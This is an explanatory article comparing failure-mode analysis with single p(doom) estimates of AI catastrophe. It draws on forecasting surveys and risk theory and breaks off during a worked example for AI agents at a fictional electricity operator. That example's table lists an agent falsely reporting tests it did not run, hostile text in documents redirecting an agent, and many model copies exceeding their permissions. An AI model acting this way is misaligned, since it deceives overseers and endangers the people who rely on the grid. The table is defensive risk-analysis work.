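# Failure mode analysis and single probability estimates as ways to assess AI catastrophe

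## Two ways to assess the risk of an AI catastrophe

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and the single probability estimate are two ways to judge how dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. In an FMEA, engineers list how each part or function of a system can fail, the consequences of each failure, and what would prevent or catch it. A single probability estimate is one overall probability that a defined catastrophe will happen by a given date. AI researchers call this estimate p(doom) when the catastrophe is human extinction or a similar disaster. FMEA has been routine in engineering for decades. The term p(doom) was insiders' shorthand until September 2026, when a resignation at the AI company Anthropic brought it to a very large audience.

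### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left Anthropic that month and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. In the reply, quoted at length in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and conceded that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger called the risk from present models low but was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said it was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. GDN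 Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how such a system would kill everyone.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's thread drew more than 110 million views, though figures like Hubinger's were already familiar in the field. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

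In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected to where the number came from. Gold argued that most people who hear a percentage from the head of alignment science at a leading laboratory take it for an expert estimate, but that the expertise and evidence to support one are lacking in this case. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates had earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, whereas nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold does not object to warnings and wants researchers to keep explaining how things could go wrong, but without the percentage.

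Gold points out that Hubinger left college in 2019, but this seems irrelevant, since Hinton, who is much further into a career, gives a similar figure. Hinton is also franker than most about where the figure comes from. In an interview quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), Hinton said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". This supports Gold's argument, but the same objection applies to low estimates, so the argument gives no reason to prefer 0.1% to 10%.

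The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was more concerned with what anyone could do with such a number. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock made experts accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting to see whether it came true. This method is of little use for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Harford's other complaint would apply even to an accurate number. He retold a story about strategic planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously asked what form that power would take. Even an accurate forecast would not have helped them anticipate laptops and game consoles.

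Other critics rejected the premise. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Newport and Hubinger thus disagree about one identifiable step on the way to disaster, which people can debate on its merits. Merely comparing a small percentage from Newport with Hubinger's larger one would not show which step they disagree about.

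### Risk, probability and frequency

Engineers met the same difficulty with nuclear reactors, and much of their vocabulary goes back to the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), they held that a risk analysis has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Each set of answers is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), Kaplan gives the example of a fire or explosion that has a likelihood of 0.01% and would cost $100,000 and injure two people. The risk is the whole set of triplets, written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage.

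Kaplan and Garrick warned against the common practice of multiplying probability by consequence. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. This produces a curve that shows the probability of at least a given level of damage. They drew a family of curves because the analyst is also unsure where the curve lies.

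A single probability estimate is one point on the curve. It is the total probability of every scenario at least as bad as the chosen catastrophe. Hubinger gave a likelihood and a consequence, but only the beginning of a scenario. An FMEA table lists many scenarios and their consequences, but does not give their total probability.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguished two meanings of likelihood. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of ten-year-old cars that fail a brake inspection, and anyone can measure it by counting. A probability, as they used the word, is a degree of confidence, which others call a subjective probability. To define such a number, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.1 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or less while blindfolded. Hubinger puts the probability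 of extinction within a decade above 0.1.

Frequencies suit events that repeat, while subjective probabilities suit what Kaplan calls "one shot" situations, such as a mission to Mars. In a mixed case common in engineering, a frequency exists but nobody has measured it well, so the analyst assigns subjective probabilities to its possible values. Extinction by AI is a one-shot event, so Kaplan and Garrick would not have accepted that a lack of data rules out estimating its probability. They wrote that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

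Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they added the condition that two rational people with the same information must arrive at the same probability, because it depends on the evidence and not on temperament. By that standard, Gold is right to ask what evidence produced the number but wrong to object that it is subjective. Hubinger gave a reason for worry, but didn't show how someone else could get from the same facts to 10% instead of 3% or 40%.

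### What counts as a catastrophe

Two people can also give different probabilities because they have different events in mind. Scribner found that some AI researchers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Amodei's 25% for things going very badly and Hubinger's figure for the death of all humans may therefore be compatible.

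Forecasters who want to check their work use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of different sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. Engineers use an even lower threshold. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) classifies a failure as catastrophic if it may cause a death or the loss of a weapon system such as an aircraft or a tank.

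| Event that counts as a catastrophe or as "doom" | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|
| One death, or the loss of one weapon system | Department of Defense |
| A billion pounds or a thousand lives (lowest level forecast) | Harford |
| 10% of the world's population (highest level forecast) | Harford |
| Loss of control over society, with or without deaths | Scribner |
| Death of all humans | Hubinger's post, in Fox LA |

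If a catastrophe is defined only by the number of deaths, raising the threshold can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, since any event that kills everyone also kills a thousand people. A low probability of extinction therefore doesn't imply a low probability of smaller disasters. Loss of control isn't measured in deaths, so an assessor who counts it has to define it separately. The engineers' threshold is so low that applying the 1980 categories to AI unchanged would put an accident that kills one person in the same top class as an accident that kills everyone.

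### Failure mode and effects analysis

A failure mode is a specific way in which a part or function fails to do what it should. The analyst gives each one a row in a table and follows its effects upwards, from the part to the assembly around it and then to the whole system. One row for an ordinary car might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Brake pipe; carries fluid pressure from the pedal to a front wheel |
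| Failure mode | Pipe leaks |
| Cause | Corrosion from road salt |
| Effect on the part | Fluid pressure drops |
| Effect on the braking system | One front brake weakens or stops working |
| Effect on the car | Longer stopping distance, pull to one side, possible collision |
| Detection controls | Warning light for low fluid; yearly inspection |
| Ratings (invented for this example) | Severity 9, occurrence 3, detection 4 |
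| Action | Coat the pipe; split the brakes into two separate circuits |

The three ratings usually run from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means the failure is hard to catch, so the 4 here reflects some confidence in the warning light. Many analysts multiply the ratings into a risk priority number, here 9 × 3 × 4 = 108, and use it to decide which rows to work on first. Because this number is a rank rather than a probability, 108 does not mean that a collision is twice as likely as at 54.

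The US military developed the method in the 1940s and documented it in 1949 as procedure MIL-P-1629, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. Rausand and Haugen (2020), in *History of Risk Assessment*, call that document the first draft of a standard for risk and reliability. However, Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that authors disagree about who invented the method and when, and that some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then.

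Two features of the 1980 military version matter for AI. First, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system, and considers combinations mainly where a failure would go unnoticed or where a backup exists. Second, the standard "does not apply to software". Engineers have since written versions of FMEA for software, but they first designed it for hardware with parts they could identify on a drawing.

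### Five questions for comparing the methods

Someone who has to assess an AI system, or judge another person's assessment, can use five questions to compare a single probability estimate with a failure mode table.

*Does the result show what to fix?* Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. That figure could help a passenger decide whether to fly, but it wouldn't help an engineer make the aircraft safer, because it doesn't identify a part to fix. The brake row directs an engineer to a pipe and a coating. However, the Department of Defense admitted in its foreword that the greatest criticism of failure mode analysis was probably "its limited use in improving designs". It mainly blamed analyses that engineers did too late or in isolation from the design work.

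An assessment is also more useful if different assessors of the same system reach the same result. Estimates of p(doom) differ widely. Scribner reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares such a spread to cardiologists who study the same scans and put the chance of heart failure at anything from 0.1% to 99%. The comparison is a little unfair, because cardiologists have seen many cases of heart failure. FMEA results can also depend on the assessor, since two teams may list different failure modes for the same system or rate the same one differently.

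Ten years of survival would do little to test a single estimate of the probability of extinction. Suppose a reader thinks the right figure for extinction by 2036 is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If humanity survives until then, Bayes' theorem lowers the reader's confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.99), or about 48%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to revise the estimate. In failure mode analysis, the occurrence rating for a common failure can be checked against records. Brake pipes, for example, leak often enough for garages to count the leaks, so the records will show if the rating is badly wrong. The rating for a failure that has never happened can't be checked this way.

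Either method could miss failures that nobody thought of, and Garrick later named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. A single estimate can in principle account for such failures, because the assessor considers every route to the catastrophe at once, including routes that no one can describe. An FMEA leaves them out because it has rows only for the failures that analysts list. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and giving it a probability too. The evidence for that probability is the experience gathered so far without such a scenario, since an analyst who had seen one would have listed it. This works tolerably for reactors of a familiar design with many years of operation. It helps much less with superintelligence, because safe operation of today's weaker models provides little evidence about a system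 that nobody has built.

The last question is whether the result can support a decision to proceed or stop. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable by itself, but only as part of the best option available, once people have compared the costs, benefits and risks of each. Coxon suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. Weighing that proposal requires the probability of catastrophe with and without the ban, but Hubinger gave one figure with no condition attached. News reports added a condition. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) wrote that the figure applies "without proper safeguards", words that do not appear in the post. An FMEA supports smaller decisions, such as whether to coat a pipe or hold back a design until someone has removed its worst failure modes, but the analyst does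 not add up the rows to get a total risk to compare with the benefits. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which applies Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk to AI, concludes that estimates without scenarios give an incomplete picture of the risk, and that scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs.

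## Making and reading a single probability estimate

To estimate a single probability of catastrophe, assessors have to define the event, set a deadline, state any conditions, choose whom to ask, word the question and combine the answers. Some of these choices can change the result tenfold or more, so readers need to know how the assessors made them.

### Event, deadline and conditions

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on short-term predictions. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

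The panel answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers. It also includes figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which don't assume either scenario and cover only the first two dates.

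| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | – | 10% |

An expert's figure of 1% could refer to a catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress or by 2050 with slow progress. According to the institute's summary, rapid progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. The figures given without a scenario are about a quarter of the way from the slow-progress figure to the rapid-progress one. This is roughly what one would expect if the experts gave rapid progress a one in four chance, though medians don't necessarily combine this way and progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

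In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's median forecast for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 was 15% from any cause and 10% from AI alone.

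The definition of the event matters as much as the deadline. A stricter definition lowers the estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in an earlier tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 but only 6% for human extinction. Superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. A lower threshold raises the estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. A catastrophe in their survey could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts thought 18 of the 24 risks were each more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. This is consistent with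 the panel's 0.3% by 2030, because a disaster that kills a million people is several hundred times too small to meet the panel's definition.

People often change these details when they repeat a figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's estimate for the next decade correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, which more than doubles the risk per year. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its own forecasts, it misreported Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly as a chance of human extinction.

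### Choosing whom to ask

The best-known comparison of panels is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts, explained them and tried to change one another's minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Estimates also differed greatly within each group. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

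The gap remained after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned, and described this follow-up in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements there stemmed from differences in worldview that had little to do with AI in particular.

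Recruitment may account for part of the gap. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A different set of experts might well have given a different median. These figures don't show that the experts were wrong, since people may join the movement because they have studied the danger and concluded that it is real.

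A self-selected audience can give far higher estimates than AI researchers do. Before a public event at Harvard University on the dangers of AI, the audience answered nearly the same extinction question that AI researchers had answered in a 2023 survey. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Small differences in wording and answer format, and two years of AI progress, may also have contributed to the gap.

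Skilled forecasters don't always give low numbers. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose 13 respondents gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. This figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38%, because a takeover need not kill everyone, but it does make citing a single "superforecasters' view" risky.

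### Wording the question

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is the best evidence on how a question's wording affects the estimate. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those they contacted. They randomly assigned many of the respondents one of three questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

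| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high as those asked the general question. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. Adding a deadline of a century made little difference, either because most respondents expected any such disaster to come within that time or because they gave the deadline little thought.

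Questions about the pace of AI progress showed even larger effects. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation until 2116. The format of the question also mattered. When respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 34 years, compared with 17 years when they gave years for fixed probabilities.

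The most extreme case comes from a public survey connected with the tournament. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the survey asked. People who had seen example odds for other unlikely events gave the much lower estimates. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's announcement, thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, since experts mostly had settled views already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

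Very small probabilities are hard to elicit in any format. The tournament's organisers explain in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat such probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about the possibility. An assessor can at least ask half the panel in percentages and half in odds, and publish both results.

### Combining the answers

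Suppose five people estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same as for the first question in the 2023 survey. The mean is much higher because an estimate can be far above 5% but at most 5 percentage points below it. If the most worried person changes 55% to 99%, the mean rises to 25% and the median stays at 5%.

If a reader thinks each of the five panel members is equally likely to have the right number, the reader should adopt the mean. The median represents a typical member's view, and a few careless or extreme answers barely affect it. But it also doesn't reflect how worried the most worried members are, even if they have the best reasons. An assessor who reports only one should explain the choice and also give the spread. A median of 5% with half the answers between 4% and 6% would suggest that people share some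 evidence or method. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, the middle half of the answers to the first question covered 19 percentage points.

Combining forecasts improves accuracy on ordinary questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of the tournament forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. Averaging can cancel errors that point in different directions, so Shendruk goes too far in objecting that an average of baseless numbers is just "a single baseless number". But averaging can't remove an error that most of the panel shares, and nobody can check whether forecasts of extinction contain such an error.

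### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters often use the Brier score to measure the accuracy of forecasts that can be checked. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

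The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The Brier score doesn't work for forecasts of human extinction, because anyone who calculates a score must have survived. The lowest forecast therefore always gets the best score, whatever the evidence was. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect score of 0.

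The tournament therefore used a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants who did this well tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction, where there is little evidence to find. Forecasters in a later tournament could also copy the published medians of the first.

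Another approach is to check how accurately the same people forecast nearer events. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%, which earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% would have earned 0.25. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, later compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. Some forecasters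 slightly overestimated progress, and most of them were leaders of AI companies.

Such a record can show who has understood the pace of AI progress. Since the 2026 panel thinks rapid progress makes catastrophe several times as likely, forecasters who keep underestimating progress have a reason to raise their estimates of the danger. But the record can't show how much they should raise them, or whose estimate is right. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not have settled whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate.

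Ordinary scores are also poor at detecting exaggerated small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the Brier score reliably showed which was better. The example is too pessimistic because it gives the forecasters different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and tens of thousands would be enough, or several hundred if every question were about an event with a probability below 1%. But no such set of questions would contain an AI-caused extinction, and skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to it.

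### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers can also test forecasts of rare events in simulated worlds, which they can replay many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 AI models reports on simulated cities, asked what would happen next, and replayed each city 1,000 times to estimate the true probabilities. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' mean forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. Part of the error comes from selecting only questions about rare events, because a forecaster who can't tell rare events from common ones will give forecasts that are too high for the rare ones.

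The finding matters because AI systems now forecast catastrophes too. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the project Harford describes, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in September 2026. Each week, several leading AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short explanations (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

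These figures are compatible with the human experts' 0.3% and 2%, but the agreement only weakly confirms them, because models that search the web can find the experts' forecasts. The test on simulated cities gives some reason to suspect the AI figures are too high, but the models in that test had only a written report to work from, and Lee and colleagues mostly ran them at the lowest reasoning setting available.

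Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that it is not yet known how far this success extends to other kinds. One other kind is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a catastrophe if AI progress speeds up, which AIRO also asks for. In a simulated strategy game, Lee and colleagues told models one true fact about the future and let them update. When the fact mattered, the models usually revised their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. None did better than a simple average from other games, which ignored the fact.

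### The argument over using the estimates in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on probabilities assigned to unique events, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They don't object to assigning such probabilities, or to companies using them privately. An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can justify one for an asteroid destroying civilisation, which they have never seen, by using physics to extrapolate from thousands of smaller impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no theory equivalent to physics, so an estimate rests only on the forecaster's judgement, which nobody can test on this kind of event.

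They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, infinitely penalizes anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess too high. With billions of lives at stake, mistaking a 0.01% risk for a 1% risk could lead a government to halt AI development unnecessarily. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development.

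The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability whether or not anyone states it. Suppose that delaying a new AI system by a year would cost $1 trillion and halve the probability of a catastrophe whose harm a government values at $500 trillion (all invented figures). The delay is worth its cost if the probability p satisfies p × 0.5 × 500 > 1, or p > 0.4%. A government that compares costs and benefits in this way and refuses the delay is acting as if p were lower than that. Stating its estimate would let others challenge it.

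Narayanan and Kapoor find such numbers hard to avoid in their own essay. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a p(doom) of 15% techno-optimistic, they objected that the figure was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimist, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a comparison of two probabilities that nobody can measure. A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because estimates too unreliable to support restrictions are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in part that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom, a political principle that does not make the risk any smaller.

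The reply is correct that governments can't avoid acting on some probability, but that doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. In the invented example, estimates between 1% and 10% would all justify the delay, so the government wouldn't need to know which was right. Estimates from 0.01% to 10% fall on both sides of the 0.4% threshold, so the government would need reasons for thinking the risk is above or below it. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to ask forecasters for their evidence and methods.

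A decision also depends on how much an action would change the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure depends only on the size of the reduction, which can't be worked out from an overall p(doom) of 10% or 1%. The survey of 272 experts came closer to what a government needs by asking about the same risks with and without countermeasures. With pragmatic measures in place, the number of risks that the experts thought more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe fell from 18 to 5.

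## Carrying out a failure mode analysis on an AI system

Suppose a regional electricity operator wants AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) to write and install the programs in its control room. Several dozen copies of one model read requests and manuals, write and test changes, and install them once a human reviewer approves. The operator and its figures are fictional, but the setting is realistic. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC warn companies that run critical infrastructure about models that drift over time and bypassed safety processes.

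Unlike the 1980 military standard, the current international standard, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers software, human work and the links between them. It gives no specific guidance on safety, so the operator has to borrow that guidance from industries that wrote their own, mainly carmaking and spaceflight.

### The team and the type of analysis

*Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, puts one reliability engineer in charge of the analysis. Designers, testers, operations staff and safety specialists supply information and check the results. At the electricity operator, the team would need control-room staff, the engineers who set up the agents, the people who review the code and a security specialist who knows how to attack such systems.

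The company that supplies the AI model should take part too, because it knows how it trained the model, while only the operator knows what happens to the grid when a substation disconnects. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the German car industry, also asks customers and suppliers to work out the effects of failures together.

A team made up only of experts may overlook what they take for granted. *Healthcare Failure Mode Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*, a version of the method for American hospitals, recommends adding people who have no detailed knowledge of the process. The team form from the Department of Veterans Affairs also has a box to confirm that every affected area is represented. For a blackout, that could mean inviting someone from a hospital or a water company.

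The team then chooses a design FMEA, a process FMEA, or both. A design FMEA covers ways a product could fail even if it is made exactly as drawn, such as a brake pipe with walls that are too thin. A process FMEA covers mistakes in the steps of making or using something, such as a worker cracking a well-designed pipe while bending it. Barsalou (2022) explains in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that the design analysis comes first.

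The operator's design FMEA covers the agents and their tools and permissions, and its process FMEA covers the steps from requesting a change to installing it, including human review. The programs that the agents write are also products, so a program that opens and closes high-voltage switches should have its own design FMEA, whether an agent or a person wrote it.

Lindsey also describes a narrower "do no harm" analysis, which considers only damage to some other system. An operator who used it to protect the grid could ignore failures that only waste the agents' time.

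### Setting the boundary and ground rules

The operator draws the boundary around the agents, their passwords and tools, the test server, the human reviewers and the installation step. The operator includes the reviewers because they are supposed to catch the model's mistakes. The grid stays outside because it would add thousands of transformers and cables that the agents never touch, but the team lists every link through which the agents can affect it. This follows the car industry's approach in the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2019), where a design FMEA includes a system's relationships with elements outside its boundary.

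The team must also decide how finely to divide the system. Lindsey's options range from whole units to single parts or steps of logic. An engineer can list the functions of a test server's components, but Touzet and colleagues point out that today's AI models are not made of parts that people designed and can interpret individually. The team therefore treats the model as a single unit and lists its permissions, tools and stored notes as separate entries.

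The ground rules determine which failures the analysis covers. Lindsey's standard rules exclude sabotage and misuse, which would rule out an attack through text that an agent reads. Like the 1980 standard, they also allow only one failure at a time. The team can still treat dozens of misbehaving copies of one model as a single failure with a common cause, because the copies share the model's weaknesses.

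A third rule is more dangerous to borrow. Lindsey gives an occurrence rating of 0 to any failure with a probability of 0.1% or less, and treats it as not credible. That may suit a scientific satellite, but it would also give a 0 to an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, since the expert panel's median probability for this was 0.08% if progress is slow. The operator should drop a failure for being improbable only if its effects are minor.

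### Listing functions and failure modes

NASA's guide to software FMEA divides the functions that need protection into those that must work and those that must not. The operator's agents must install approved changes and must not install anything else. If the team lists only what the agents are meant to do, it may miss the second kind.

Lindsey's analysts consider how each function could be lost, weakened or excessive. NASA's guide adds events that happen at the wrong time or in the wrong order. For example, an agent could fail to install an approved change, install half of it, install it during the evening peak in demand or install a change nobody approved. If the consequences depend on the time of day, the team can split one failure mode into several rows.

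A complete table can have hundreds of rows. The four below are enough to show the procedure. All the ratings are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Main cause | Effect on the grid | Existing controls | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A faulty change passes review | Reviewers have too little time | One district loses power for hours | Automatic tests; human review | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
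| B. The agent reports tests it did not run | The test server is often down, and a report is enough to close the task | Alarm software fails; staff run part of the grid by hand for a day | Reviewers spot-check test logs | 6 | 6 | 5 | 180 |
| C. Hostile text the agent reads redirects it | The agent treats text in a document as an instruction | An outsider gains access and cuts power, endangering lives | Text filter; alerts on unusual actions | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
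| D. Many copies exceed their authority | The copies share one model and have more permissions than they need | The whole region loses power for days | Permission checks; monitor that watches each agent separately | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |

Rows A and B belong mainly to the process FMEA, and rows C and D to the design FMEA.

### Tracing effects and finding causes

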